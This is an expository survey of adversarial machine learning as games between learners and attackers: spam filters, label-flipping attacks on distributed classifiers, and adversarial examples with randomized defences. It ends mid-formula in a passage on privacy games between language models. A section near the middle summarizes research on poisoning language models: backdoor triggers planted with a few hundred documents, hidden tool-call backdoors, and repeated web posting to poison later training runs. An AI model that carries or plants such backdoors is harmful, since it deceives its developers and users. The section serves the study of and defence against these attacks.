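A spammer can open an account with the provider and test messages on the filter before sending them to anyone else. *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) therefore has the provider commit to a filter first, which the spammer then sees in full. The provider chooses the filter's weights expecting the spammer to make the best response to them.

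One version has a simple solution. Suppose the target scores are at least 1 for spam and at most −1 for legitimate mail, and every sender will lower its message's score by 0.3. Training then aims for at least 1.3 for spam and at most −0.7 for legitimate mail, so that both meet their targets after the senders' changes.

In general, the filter's problem contains the sender's problem, and such nested problems are hard to solve. Brückner and Scheffer reduced theirs to a single problem by assuming that the sender can change features without restriction. Even then, their algorithm guarantees only a local optimum, which no small adjustment can improve but which may be far from the best solution.

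On the same four collections, the Stackelberg filter with a logistic loss beat ordinary logistic regression in 57 batches and lost in 5. It also beat, by 48 to 9, a Stackelberg filter designed for a sender who wanted to do as much harm as possible. Against the filter from the simultaneous game, the result was 16 to 14. The assumption about the sender's aims mattered more than the order of play, but this is a poor test of the order because the mail was already recorded and its senders couldn't react to a published filter.

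Few providers publish their filters in full. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called it unrealistic to assume that an attacker knows the classifier perfectly, and studied how one could learn about it by sending queries. According to Dasgupta and Collins, a few thousand queries were enough to find a disguise within 17 per cent of the lowest possible cost. The Stackelberg assumption is therefore pessimistic, but only slightly if the spammer can test messages freely.

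### The least-squares case

With squared losses, it is possible to write down the spammer's reply exactly. Let *x* be the list of a message's features, *w* the filter's weights and *w*·*x* the message's score. The spammer wants the score to be *z* and pays *g* per unit of squared change, so it picks the new message *x*′ that minimizes

(*w*·*x*′ − *z*)² + *g*|*x*′ − *x*|².

Setting the derivative to zero gives

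*w*(*w*·*x*′ − *z*) + *g*(*x*′ − *x*) = 0.

The spammer therefore changes each feature in proportion to its weight. Taking the product of this equation with *w* and solving for the new score gives

*w*·*x*′ = (*g*(*w*·*x*) + |*w*|²*z*) / (*g* + |*w*|²),

which is a weighted average of the old score and the one the spammer wants. Putting this back into the equation gives the new message:

*x*′ = *x* + *w*(*z* − *w*·*x*) / (*g* + |*w*|²).

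If a message has one feature, *x* = 2, and *w* = 1, *z* = 0 and *g* = 1, the spammer changes the feature to 2 + (0 − 2)/2 = 1, which lowers the score from 2 to 1. The spammer's loss is 1 for the remaining score plus 1 for the change, or 2 in total. The loss would be 4 if the spammer left the message alone or changed the feature all the way to 0.

When the filter trains, it replaces each message's score with the score after the spammer's reply, and picks the weights that bring these scores closest to the correct labels. Suppose the training data are this spam message, with a label of 1, and a legitimate message at *x* = 0, with a label of 0. Ordinary least squares would choose *w* = 0.5, which gives the spam message a score of exactly 1, but the spammer would lower that score to 0.8. The score after the spammer's reply is 2*w*/(1 + *w*²), which reaches 1 at *w* = 1, so a filter that anticipates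 the reply chooses *w* = 1, double the least-squares weight. Doubling the weight again, to *w* = 2, would bring the score back down to 0.8, because a larger weight also makes each change more effective for the spammer.

### Finding the best weights

The weights appear in both the numerator and the denominator of the new score, which makes the training problem non-convex. In the example, an algorithm that started at *w* = −2 and always moved downhill would head towards minus infinity and never reach *w* = 1.

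Wei, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality*, trace how researchers got around this. Bishop, Tran-Thanh and Gerding found the global optimum in 2020 by converting the problem to semidefinite programs, a type of convex problem that becomes expensive at large sizes. Wang and colleagues replaced these with a cheaper convex program in 2021. In 2022 they changed the variables to

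*u* = 2√*g* *w* / (*g* + |*w*|²) and *v* = (|*w*|² − *g*) / (|*w*|² + *g*).

The squares of these new variables always add up to 1, so every choice of weights corresponds to a point on a sphere. The new score is √*g*(*u*·*x*)/2 + *z*(1 + *v*)/2, which has no denominator. The problem is now ordinary least squares restricted to the sphere. In the example, the sphere is a circle, on which plus and minus infinity are the same point. The downhill path from *w* = −2 now passes through that point and continues to *w* = 1.

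Wei and colleagues solve the sphere problem with an algorithm that keeps two copies of the solution. It updates one to reduce the squared error, ignoring the sphere, and keeps the other on the sphere. Repeated corrections bring the two copies together. Most of the computation is factoring one large matrix, which the algorithm does only once.

The tests covered problems with up to 30,000 features. With 15,000 training examples and one nonzero entry in 10,000, the algorithm took 0.7 seconds, compared with 1.3 seconds for an earlier iterative solver and almost six minutes for the convex program. With 90,000 examples, the earlier solver was faster, taking 2.8 seconds while the algorithm took 9.0. On less sparse data with 10,000 features and 20,000 examples, the algorithm and the earlier solver each took about 16 seconds.

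Wei and colleagues' argument that their method always reaches the global optimum has a gap. They show that the method ends at a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for an optimum, but on a sphere, points other than the global optimum can satisfy them too. In the example, *w* = −1 satisfies them, although it is the worst possible choice. Better evidence for the claim is that on real data about wine, buildings and insurance, their results matched those of the convex program to within one part in 10,000.

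None of these tests used e-mail. The four e-mail collections contain between about 215,000 and 582,000 distinct features, mostly words. Before training, however, Brückner and colleagues compressed these to as many combined features as there were training messages, which was 400 in most tests and never more than 3,200.

### The price of a change

All these filters require the spammer's cost of changing a message as an input. Suppose the filter in the example blocks any message that scores above 0.5. If the real cost is 0.25 instead of the assumed 1, the spammer lowers the score to 0.4 and gets through. Even a filter that used the correct cost could not keep the score above 0.5.

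A filter's designer may be unable to estimate the price from past mail. Brückner and colleagues tried, holding back the newest part of their training data as a test, but the filter scored about the same on it whatever price they assumed. The assumed price mattered much more on later mail, which a designer doesn't yet have.

Treating all senders as one player causes a similar problem. If half the spammers face a price of 1 and half a price of 0.25, training a filter for the average price assumes that every spam message in the example will end up at 0.79. Messages from the first group actually score 0.97 and those from the second 0.45, so half the spam gets through. A Bayesian game with several types of spammer would avoid this, but it requires knowing how common each type is.

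The least-squares formula also lets the spammer change features by any amount. If a feature records whether the word "flights" appears, with *x* = 1 for yes, the spammer in the example would move it to 0.5, a value no actual email can have. Real spammers must either keep the word or remove it, and removing it would defeat the purpose of an advertisement for flights. Dalvi and colleagues' spammer is more realistic in this respect, because it can only add words or use synonyms. Brückner and colleagues acknowledge that allowing in-between values tends to make the filter more defensive than necessary. The same difficulty arises with small changes to images and prompts, which must also keep their meaning.

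### People who don't optimise

The spammer in these games makes a change whenever the gain outweighs the loss. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) replaces this player with one who follows prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh gains and losses. Its examples include a loan applicant who temporarily inflates their reported income to look more creditworthy.

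People in this model weigh losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains. They also overrate small chances and underrate large ones. With the settings used in the experiments, they treat a 5 per cent chance of success as 11 per cent and an 80 per cent chance as 68 per cent.

A classifier that expects rational behaviour can err in either direction when people behave differently. Suppose a lender would normally require a credit score of 600 but raises the threshold to 650 because it expects applicants to inflate their scores by 50. A sound applicant with a score of 620 who decides not to bother inflating it is rejected, while an unsound applicant with 580 who inflates it by 80 gets the loan.

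Lv and colleagues trained classifiers on six datasets, including one of spam. On the spam data, a classifier trained for rational senders was right 83.9 per cent of the time against rational senders and 78.4 per cent against biased ones. A classifier trained for biased senders was right 82.9 per cent of the time against rational senders and 89.3 per cent against biased ones. When a fifth of the senders were rational and the rest biased, the classifier trained for biased senders was right 86.7 per cent of the time and the other 78.2 per cent.

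The experiment simulated biased senders with the kinds of bias that the second classifier was designed for. It therefore shows how much worse a classifier performs when it is designed for the wrong behaviour, but not how real people behave. Prospect theory also seems to describe someone applying for one loan better than it describes a spammer who sends a million messages and can count how many arrive.

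Lv and colleagues propose estimating the biases from records of people's features before and after they change them. A lender might have such records for returning applicants, but a spam filter rarely receives the original version of a spammer's message.

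## Flipped labels in the training data of a distributed classifier

Few games model poisoning, in which a spammer corrupts a filter's training data instead of disguising messages. Dasgupta and Collins compare game models and classify only one, the spam game of Dalvi and colleagues, as an attack on training data, but the spammer in that game does not alter the training data.

Zhang and Zhu, in *Secure and Resilient Distributed Machine Learning Under Adversarial Environments* (2015), modeled a game in which several computers, or nodes, train a classifier together and an attacker controls some of them. The attacker alters the training examples, for instance by changing how often a word appears in a message. They introduced an attacker who flips labels, marking spam as legitimate or the reverse, in *A game-theoretic analysis of label flipping attacks on distributed support vector machines* (2017).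 They covered both attacks in *Security of Distributed Machine Learning* (2020).

### The learner, the attacker and the messages

The classifier is a support vector machine, which separates two classes with a flat boundary that leaves the widest possible gap between them. If no such boundary separates the classes completely, training allows errors but penalises each one according to how far the example lies on the wrong side.

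Let *y* be 1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail, and let *w*·*x* + *b* be a message's score. The learner picks the weights *w* and the constant *b* that minimize

½|*w*|² + *C* × Σ max(0, 1 − *y*(*w*·*x* + *b*)),

where the sum covers the training examples at all nodes. Small weights mean a wide gap, and *C* sets the penalty for errors. Each node has its own copy of *w* and *b* and sees only its own examples, but neighbouring nodes' copies must agree. In a connected network, all nodes should therefore end up with the classifier that one computer would have learned from all the data.

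The attacker knows the data, the algorithm and the network. It can flip at most *Q* labels at each node it controls, and each flip costs it *c*. If *y*′ stands for the labels after the flips, the minimax problem is

min over *w*, *b*; max over flips: ½|*w*|² + *C* × Σ max(0, 1 − *y*′(*w*·*x* + *b*)) − *c* × (number of flips).

As in Dritsoula and colleagues' game, the best responses are the same as in a zero-sum game, here because the learner's choice of classifier doesn't affect what the attacker spends on flipping labels. Zhang and Zhu also let the attacker flip a fraction of a label, which makes the attacker's problem a linear program.

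The nodes solve the problem in rounds. First, at each node it controls, the attacker picks the label flips that most increase the current classifier's loss. Every node then refits its classifier to its own examples, with a penalty for differing from its neighbours' latest versions. It sends its neighbours its new weights but none of its data. Finally, it adds half the total difference between its weights and theirs to a running correction. A node with a weight of 0.6 and neighbours at 0.4 and 0.5 adds 0.15, which pushes its weight down in the next round.

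Zhang and Zhu (2018), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Design Secure and Resilient Distributed Support Vector Machines*, give a convergence proof for the version with shifted examples. They show that the nodes reach the best response to a fixed attack. Their argument that this leads to a saddle point is weaker, because players who keep switching to their best responses can cycle without reaching one, as in the alarm game.

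### Six messages on a line

Suppose the only feature is the number of suspicious words. Three legitimate messages contain 0, 2 and 4 of them, three spam messages contain 8, 10 and 12, and *C* is 1. The boundary is at 6, halfway between the closest messages of the two classes.

If the attacker marks the message with 8 suspicious words as legitimate, the boundary moves to 9, and new spam with 7 or 8 suspicious words gets through. If one node holds the messages with 4 and 8 suspicious words and two other nodes hold the rest, an attacker who controls only the first node can move the boundary for all three.

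The next table compares the effects of flipping each of the spam labels.

| Flipped message | Boundary | Learner's loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0.13 |
| 8 words | 9 | 0.50 |
| 10 words | 8 | 2.53 |
| 12 words | 7 | 3.39 |

The attacker in the game maximizes the learner's loss on the altered training data. If it can flip one label without penalty, it chooses that of the message with 12 words (or, by symmetry, the one with none), although this moves the boundary least. If it can split the flip, the saddle point has half a flip on each of these two messages, and the boundary stays at 6. A real attacker cares about errors on new messages, so the game can understate the damage a given number of flips could do.

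Extra clean data can undo the effect of a flip. After the flip that moved the boundary to 9, one additional correctly labelled spam message with 8 suspicious words brings the boundary back to 7, and a second brings it to 6.

### Which networks did worst

Most of the experiments used Spambase, a collection of e-mails described by 57 features, mainly word frequencies. In the label-flipping tests in *Security of Distributed Machine Learning*, the nodes shared 240 training messages, and the attacker flipped half the labels at each node it controlled.

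| Network | Nodes attacked | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 nodes, all linked | All | 10.6% | 29.4% |
| 6 nodes, two neighbours each | All | 11.6% | 32.3% |
| 12 nodes, two neighbours each | All | 13.5% | 35.0% |
| 6 nodes, uneven links | 3 best connected | 11.7% | 29.5% |
| 6 nodes, uneven links | 3 least connected | 11.7% | 26.9% |

Zhang and Zhu conclude that networks with more nodes and fewer links are more vulnerable, and that attacks on well-connected nodes do the most damage. The effect of size and sparsity is small here. The larger and sparser networks already made more errors without an attack, and the attack raised the error rate by 18.8, 20.7 and 21.5 percentage points in the first three rows. In the 2015 tests with shifted examples, attacks on 20 nodes also did more harm than attacks on 10, but the attacker had a separate budget for each node, so its total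 budget had doubled.

The position of the attacked node mattered more in the 2018 tests, where the attacker shifted examples at one node out of six. The error rate for telling handwritten 2s from 9s was about 14 per cent without an attack. In a star-shaped network, it rose to 46.7 per cent when the attacked node was at the centre and to 41.9 per cent when it was an outer node. In a line, it rose to 43.4 per cent for an inner node and 33.5 per cent for an end node.

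These attacks were extreme. Zhang and Zhu limit the size of the shifts because the learner would notice very large ones, but in the matching test on spam, the limit allowed a shift of 10 million units, even though most of the features are percentages.

The minimax problem also doesn't explain why a node's position matters. It uses the links only to require that neighbours agree, which in any connected network means that all the nodes must agree. Its exact solution is therefore the same for a star and a line. The differences probably arose because Zhang and Zhu stopped each run when the average error levelled off, which can happen before the nodes fully agree. Real systems also stop after a limited number of messages, so it may still be worth giving well-connected nodes extra protection.

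The learner in this game can't discard suspicious examples or cut off a node, although Zhang and Zhu later proposed four defences against shifted data. A node under attack also still follows the training procedure, but on false data. An attacker who controlled the node could make it send false weights instead. When Zhang and Zhu tested attacks that added noise to the messages, the classifier did no better than guessing once the attacker had compromised more than half of the nodes or links.

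### A share or a number

*Q* is a number of labels, but the experiments set it as a share, half of each node's data. Budgets are also often stated as shares in research on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. According to *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), most of this work assumes that the attacker controls at most 5 per cent of the training data, because an outsider has to avoid alerting the developer, a constraint that a malicious developer does not face.

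If an attacker needs to corrupt a fixed share of the data, larger datasets are safer. Zhang and Zhu's results fit this view. When they increased the training examples at the attacked node from 50 to 100 without changing the attacker's budget, the error rate on spam fell from 37.8 to 33.7 per cent.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that language models behave differently. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and trained the larger ones on proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text, each containing ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. An attack succeeded if the model produced gibberish after the trigger and behaved normally otherwise.

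The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training data. An earlier study had assumed that an attacker could poison 0.1 per cent, which would have been about 155,000 documents of the same length.

When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an existing model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, the number of poisoned examples also mattered most. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

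Clean data probably protects the spam classifier better because it contradicts the flipped labels, as the extra messages with 8 suspicious words did. A backdoor depends on a trigger that clean data doesn't contain. If a linear classifier had a feature that was 1 when the trigger was present and 0 otherwise, no number of clean examples would directly affect that feature's weight.

The figure of 250 documents applies to a simple behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that it doesn't prove so few could teach a frontier model to steal data. *SilentCall* (2026) tested a more complex backdoor that makes a model issue hidden calls to its software tools. In 161 fine-tuning runs, a model with 4 billion parameters never learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up 49 per cent of the data. With about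 1,000 or more, it often did. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data, though the amount of clean data varied only fourfold.

The share of poisoned examples still mattered, because when they outnumbered the clean ones, the model tended to misbehave without the trigger, which made the attack easy to detect. An attacker may therefore have to use a minimum number of poisoned examples and keep their share below a maximum, whereas Zhang and Zhu's budget sets only an upper limit.

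### When training doesn't end

Zhang and Zhu's game ends when the nodes settle on a classifier, but developers of language models keep training new versions, often on text from the public web, where an attacker can keep adding documents. Suppose an attacker posts 25 poisoned documents a month and a developer trains a new model every ten months on everything collected. The first model is trained on 250 poisoned documents and the second on 500, even if they make up a smaller share of the second model's data. A filter that removed 90 per cent of them would delay the attacker, who would need to post 2,500 documents for 250 to remain.

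The developer has some advantages in this longer game. Souly and colleagues point out that the attacker must choose its documents first, and the developer can then inspect both the data and the trained model. In the spam games, by contrast, the filter often comes first and the spammer adapts to it. But the attacker can adapt in this game too, by testing whether the trigger works after a model's release and changing the next batch of documents.

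Later training can also weaken a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger and then continued training on clean text, the attack gradually became less reliable. The speed of this decline depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples. They didn't test whether their backdoors would survive the further training that turns a language model into an assistant.

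*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested whether a backdoor in a model that acts as an agent survives further training. With 0.1 per cent of the initial training data poisoned and 32 attempts allowed, the backdoor's success rate was 0.2 per cent after initial training, 22.5 per cent after the first stage of further training and 20 per cent after the third. A developer who tested the model only after initial training would probably have missed the backdoor. This was a single run with far more than 250 poisoned documents, so it doesn't show whether a backdoor from a small, fixed number of documents would last as long.

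Zhang and Zhu let their attacker start and stop during training. The error rate rose quickly when the attack began and returned slowly to normal after it ended. But in that test, the training data became clean again as soon as the attacker stopped. Poisoned documents that a developer has already collected stay in the dataset until someone finds and removes them.

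## Adversarial examples as a game between classifier and attacker

An attacker who can't corrupt a classifier's training data can still alter the trained classifier's inputs. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) defines an adversarial example as an input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. Most research on images uses a narrower definition, in which the attacker starts with a given picture and makes changes that a person would hardly notice. In the spam games, each change lowered the spammer's payoff, but here the attacker faces no penalty for changes within a fixed limit, which is similar to the limit on the jammer's power in Başar's game.

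Much of this research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each pixel has three colour values between 0 and 255, and the attacker can usually raise or lower every value by up to 8. Researchers write this limit as 8/255.

Such small changes can matter because there are so many of them. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in total. Suppose a linear classifier rescales these values to between 0 and 1 and gives each a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. Changing one value by 8/255 moves the image's score by only 0.0003, but changing all of them by that amount, each in the direction that helps the attacker, moves it by almost 1.

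### The minimax problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the defender's problem as

min over *θ* of E[ max over *δ* in *S* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ].

Here *x* is an image, *y* is its correct label, *θ* is the network's weights, and *S* is the set of changes *δ* the attacker can make. The loss *L* is large when the network is wrong, and E is the average over all images. The attacker chooses the change that makes the loss largest for each image, and the defender chooses the weights that minimize the average of these losses. A defender who got this average close to zero would have a guarantee against every change in *S*, much as Başar's receiver does against every jammer within the power limit.

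The defender moves first, as in the Stackelberg spam game. The attacker then sees the weights, the image and the label before choosing a change, while the defender knows only what changes are possible. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the defender would have a large advantage if the attacker had to commit to a method first, because the altered images would have a stable pattern and the defender could collect some and train on them. Accuracy also depends on what the attacker knows. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network classified 46 per cent of images correctly against attackers who could see its weights, and 64 per cent against attackers who couldn't.

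For a linear classifier, the attacker can easily find the worst change by moving every value as far as possible against the sign of its weight. A neural network's loss has many separate peaks, and finding the highest one is NP-hard in general, so no known efficient method always works. Attackers therefore use an approximate search called projected gradient descent, which repeatedly changes each colour value slightly in the direction that raises the loss and brings any value that has gone too far back within the limit. In adversarial training, the defender runs this search on each batch of training images and adjusts the network to classify the altered images correctly.

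Mądry and colleagues ran the search from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images and found that the final losses were very similar. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, but acknowledged that the search could have missed isolated points with higher loss.

An incomplete search makes a classifier look more robust than it is. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), networks trained with one fast method classified 51.3 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly under projected gradient descent, but only 42.4 per cent under AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks. Networks trained against a weak search, which altered images in a single large step, classified 84.9 per cent of unaltered images correctly but none of those altered by AutoAttack. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 published defences that later attacks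 showed to be weaker than reported.

### What robustness costs

The 46 per cent figure was among the best in 2017. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares robust and ordinary models using results from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests classifiers with AutoAttack. Under the same limit of 8/255, the most robust CIFAR-10 model classifies 75.3 per cent of attacked images correctly. The leaderboard's latest entries for this test are from 2024.

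That model also classifies 93.6 per cent of unaltered images correctly, compared with 99.5 per cent for the best ordinary classifier. Bunzel objects that papers on robustness rarely report this second figure, so readers can't tell how much a defence reduces accuracy. Part of the difference comes from the choice of network. All 98 robust models on this test lost an average of 12 percentage points of accuracy relative to the best ordinary classifier, but about 7.6 points relative to ordinary networks of the same or a similar design.

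Whether the most robust model is worth using depends on how often attacks happen. If every attack on the ordinary classifier succeeds, the robust one makes fewer mistakes overall only when attackers alter more than about 7 per cent of the images. If a successful attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the threshold falls below 1 per cent. The minimax problem omits this calculation because it assumes that the attacker alters every image.

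A score of 100 per cent may also be impossible. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) describes a small experiment in which people looked at the attacked images that a leading model had misclassified. Assuming they would also recognise every image the model got right, people would score about 90 per cent, compared with the model's 74. They did much better on the unaltered versions of the same images. Some changes within the limit therefore affect what people see, although the minimax problem assumes that the correct label stays the same.

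### Why a random choice can help

Suppose a defender has two classifiers, and a different small change fools each of them. An attacker who knows which one the defender is using always wins. If the defender picks one at random after the attacker has chosen a change, the defender classifies correctly half the time. Dasgupta and Collins describe earlier spam research that used the same idea in a filter that switches at random among several classifiers.

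*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with points on a line. Half the data lie at 0 and are labelled "minus". The other half are labelled "plus" and are split equally between −1 and 1. The attacker can move any point by up to 1. The first of two classifiers labels a point "plus" only if it lies to the left of −0.5, and the second only if it lies to the right of 0.5.

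Without an attack, each classifier is wrong a quarter of the time because it misses one of the two "plus" groups. An attacker can make it wrong every time by moving the "plus" points to 0 and the "minus" points to whichever side the classifier labels "plus". If the defender chooses between the classifiers with equal probability, moving a "minus" point to either side fools the chosen classifier only half the time, and the overall error falls from 1 to 3/4.

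The attacker must also randomise. If it always moved the "minus" points to the right, the defender could switch to the first classifier and reduce the error to 1/2. When the attacker moves each "minus" point left or right with equal probability, the two classifiers have the same error, and the players' mixed strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

This equilibrium depends on the defender having only those two classifiers. A classifier that always answered "minus" would be wrong half the time whatever the attacker did, which is better than the equilibrium error rate of 3/4. So the example shows that a mixture can beat each of its parts, but not that it can beat every individual classifier.

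### Two theorems about mixtures

*Randomization matters* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) proves the stronger result that no pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium when the attacker incurs a small penalty for altering images. The penalty depends on either the share of images altered or the average size of the changes.

The reason is similar to the one that kept Dalvi and colleagues' spam filter from settling. Because of the penalty, the attacker alters only images close enough to the classifier's boundary to cross it. The region just past the boundary then fills with disguised images, so the defender does better to classify that region differently, and the attacker must then alter images in a different way. Without a penalty, the attacker has no reason to leave any image unaltered. In one simple case, it pushes every image as far as possible towards the other class, and play settles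 because the original boundary remains the defender's best choice.

Pinot and colleagues also showed how to improve on any single classifier. The defender trains a second classifier as the best response to the strongest attack on the first, and uses it occasionally. Suppose the attacker gains 1 for fooling the classifier and incurs a penalty of 0.2 for altering an image. If the defender uses the second classifier 15 per cent of the time, a change that fools only the second isn't worth making, because its expected gain of 0.15 is less than the penalty. A change that fools only the first now works 85 per cent of the time instead of always. With a smaller penalty, the defender must use the second classifier less often to guarantee a benefit. As the penalty approaches zero, the mixture in their theorem becomes almost the same as the first classifier alone.

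Meunier and colleagues dropped the penalty and let the attacker randomise too. They proved that the defender can get arbitrarily close to the same average loss whether it commits to a mixture first or responds to an attacker who has already committed. Approximate mixed equilibria, in which neither player could gain more than a tiny amount by switching, therefore always exist. The theorem requires the loss to have an upper limit and to meet a mild continuity condition. A loss that counts errors meets both requirements for ordinary neural networks. An exact equilibrium exists if the defender chooses from a finite list of classifiers, or under stricter conditions on the loss and the range of weights.

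The theorem doesn't imply that randomising always helps, because a single classifier can be optimal if the classes are far enough apart. For example, if all the "minus" points were at −3 and all the "plus" points at 3, an attacker who could move each point by at most 1 would never get one across a boundary at 0.

### Testing a random defence

Pinot and colleagues tested a mixture of two classifiers on CIFAR-10, using an adversarially trained classifier 80 per cent of the time and a second classifier otherwise. The mixture classified 55 per cent of attacked images correctly, compared with 42 per cent for a single adversarially trained classifier. On unaltered images, the mixture scored 80 per cent and the single classifier 83 per cent.

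The figure of 55 per cent looks too high. An attacker could ignore the second classifier and use the changes that work best against the first. If the first is as vulnerable as the single classifier in the comparison, it will be right 42 per cent of the time. Even if the second classifier were always right, the mixture's score would be at most

0.8 × 42 + 0.2 × 100 = 53.6 per cent.

The attack used in the test was therefore probably weaker than this simple alternative, even though Pinot and colleagues designed it for the mixture. They acknowledge that their method has no guaranteed accuracy and that researchers have repeatedly found better attacks on published defences.

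Meunier and colleagues found a smaller benefit when they trained up to four networks against attacks on the whole mixture. The mixtures beat one adversarially trained network by more than 1 percentage point, with no additional loss of accuracy on unaltered images. Training took about four times as long with two networks and twelve times as long with four. Each result was the better of two runs, and they caution that the experiments took too much computation to allow precise conclusions.

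RobustBench's rules exclude classifiers that use randomness, unless they have a proven guarantee of robustness. Its maintainers argue that random defences often only make gradient-based attacks harder to run, without making the classifier much more robust. A search may make little progress when the classifier changes at every step, but an attacker who knows the probabilities can average over the classifiers and search for a change to the input that works well against the mixture.

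Random choice also helps the defender less if the attacker can try again. If a change works half the time and the defender makes a fresh choice for each submission, an attacker who submits the same image three times succeeds at least once with probability 7/8. The game in the theorems is closer to a single upload to a website that then blocks the account than to a road sign that a car's camera photographs many times.

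### When training goes in circles

Adversarial training resembles a game in which the players take turns making their best responses. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, proved that this can fail even when the game has a pure equilibrium with a robust classifier. They studied linear classifiers and an attacker with no penalty, so Pinot and colleagues' result doesn't apply.

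Suppose a feature averages 0.01 for cats and −0.01 for dogs, and the attacker can shift it by 0.02. If the classifier treats high values as evidence of a cat, the attacker lowers the feature for cats and raises it for dogs. The averages become −0.01 for cats and 0.01 for dogs, so the retrained classifier treats high values as evidence of a dog. The attacker then raises the original values for cats and lowers them for dogs, which gives averages of 0.03 and −0.03, and the next classifier returns to the first rule.

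In equilibrium, the attacker shifts the feature by only 0.01. This makes both averages zero, so the classifier ignores the feature. The attacker then has no reason to choose a different shift, because changing an ignored feature doesn't affect the loss. But an attacker who always shifts as far as possible never chooses 0.01, so taking turns doesn't lead to this equilibrium.

Balcan and colleagues tested this with about 2,000 weak features of this kind and one robust feature that was right 70 per cent of the time. Turn-taking produced a classifier that was always vulnerable to attack, despite being perfectly accurate on unaltered data. They then put the formula for the worst change directly into the training problem, so that training accounted for the attacker's reply when setting the weights. This classifier scored about 70 per cent with and without an attack. In a second test, on handwritten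 0s and 1s, the direct method reached about 80 per cent accuracy under attack after ten rounds, while turn-taking reached 20 per cent.

Ordinary adversarial training can still be useful despite this result. In the test with handwritten digits, the classifier normally took five small training steps between attacks. When it took only one, turn-taking was about as robust as the direct method, but it got worse as the number of steps rose. A network that changes only slightly before the next attack can rely less on the attacker's last move. Mądry and colleagues' method also updates the network in small steps, which may explain why it works better than the theorem suggests. The direct method isn't available for neural networks, because they have no formula for the worst change.

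### Which attackers make small changes?

All these results depend on the set *S*. Gilmer and colleagues asked which real attackers have to keep their changes too small to see, and sorted attackers by what an altered input must preserve.

| What the attacker must preserve | Example |
|---|---|
| The exact appearance of a given input | No compelling case found |
| The content of a given input | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
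| The look of a genuine input | A disguise that fools a face-recognition camera without alarming the guards |
| A message or function | Spam that still advertises, or malware that still runs |
| Nothing | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

People who watch a pirated boxing match don't mind if the picture is cropped or filmed from a television screen, so a pirate trying to evade detection can make visible changes. An attacker who wants self-driving cars to crash could knock over a stop sign or put a bag over it instead of subtly altering it, which is the attack researchers often mention. Cars must cope with missing signs anyway. Gilmer and colleagues doubt that a car would be safer with a classifier that resists invisible changes but makes more mistakes on ordinary signs.

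A limit on each colour value is also a poor measure of what people notice. An attacker who shifts a picture of fine black and white stripes sideways by one pixel barely changes how it looks, but changes many values by 255, far beyond the limit of 8.

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, compared attacks in research with those in practice and argued that real attackers mostly use simple tactics. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the argument to intrusion detection. An outsider can't see a deployed detector's weights and usually can't send it test queries. Many features of network traffic depend on one another, so an attacker can't change them independently. The paper cites Apruzzese and colleagues' observation that there was no concrete evidence of anyone using gradients to evade detection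 in a real intrusion. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, add that researchers often study a model in isolation, although in practice it is part of a larger system.

Mądry and colleagues see robustness to a precisely defined set of changes as a "stepping stone" towards fully resistant models. There is a good argument for using small changes as a minimal test. An attacker who can make every change in *S* and others besides can cause a worst-case loss at least as high, so a classifier that fails against *S* will also fail against that attacker. This argument fits someone who uploads digital images better than it fits a malware author, who may be unable to make tiny adjustments to a program's features.

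Passing the test is much weaker evidence than failing it. According to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), adversarial training protects mainly against the kinds of attack used in training. A classifier that withstands changes of 8/255 may still fail on a cropped or rotated picture. The test is therefore an easy way to find fragile models, but a defender needs to test against a more realistic set of attacks before giving up 6 percentage points of ordinary accuracy.

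### Language models that train against each other

Text has no obvious equivalent of the 8/255 limit on pixel changes, since adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning. In a game between language models, one model can instead generate attacks against the other, and a score can measure how well they work. *Beyond Local vs. External* (Yao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to protect users' privacy.

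In their game, a user wants help from a large model in the cloud without revealing the real question. A biomedical researcher, for instance, may not want to disclose which compound she is testing against a cancer. A small model on her own computer, the defender, breaks the question into vaguer ones and sends those to the cloud. Another local model combines the answers. The attacker is a language model that reads the vaguer questions and tries to reconstruct the original. The defender's reward is

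*α* × (quality of the final answer) − *β* × (similarity of the reconstruction to the original question),

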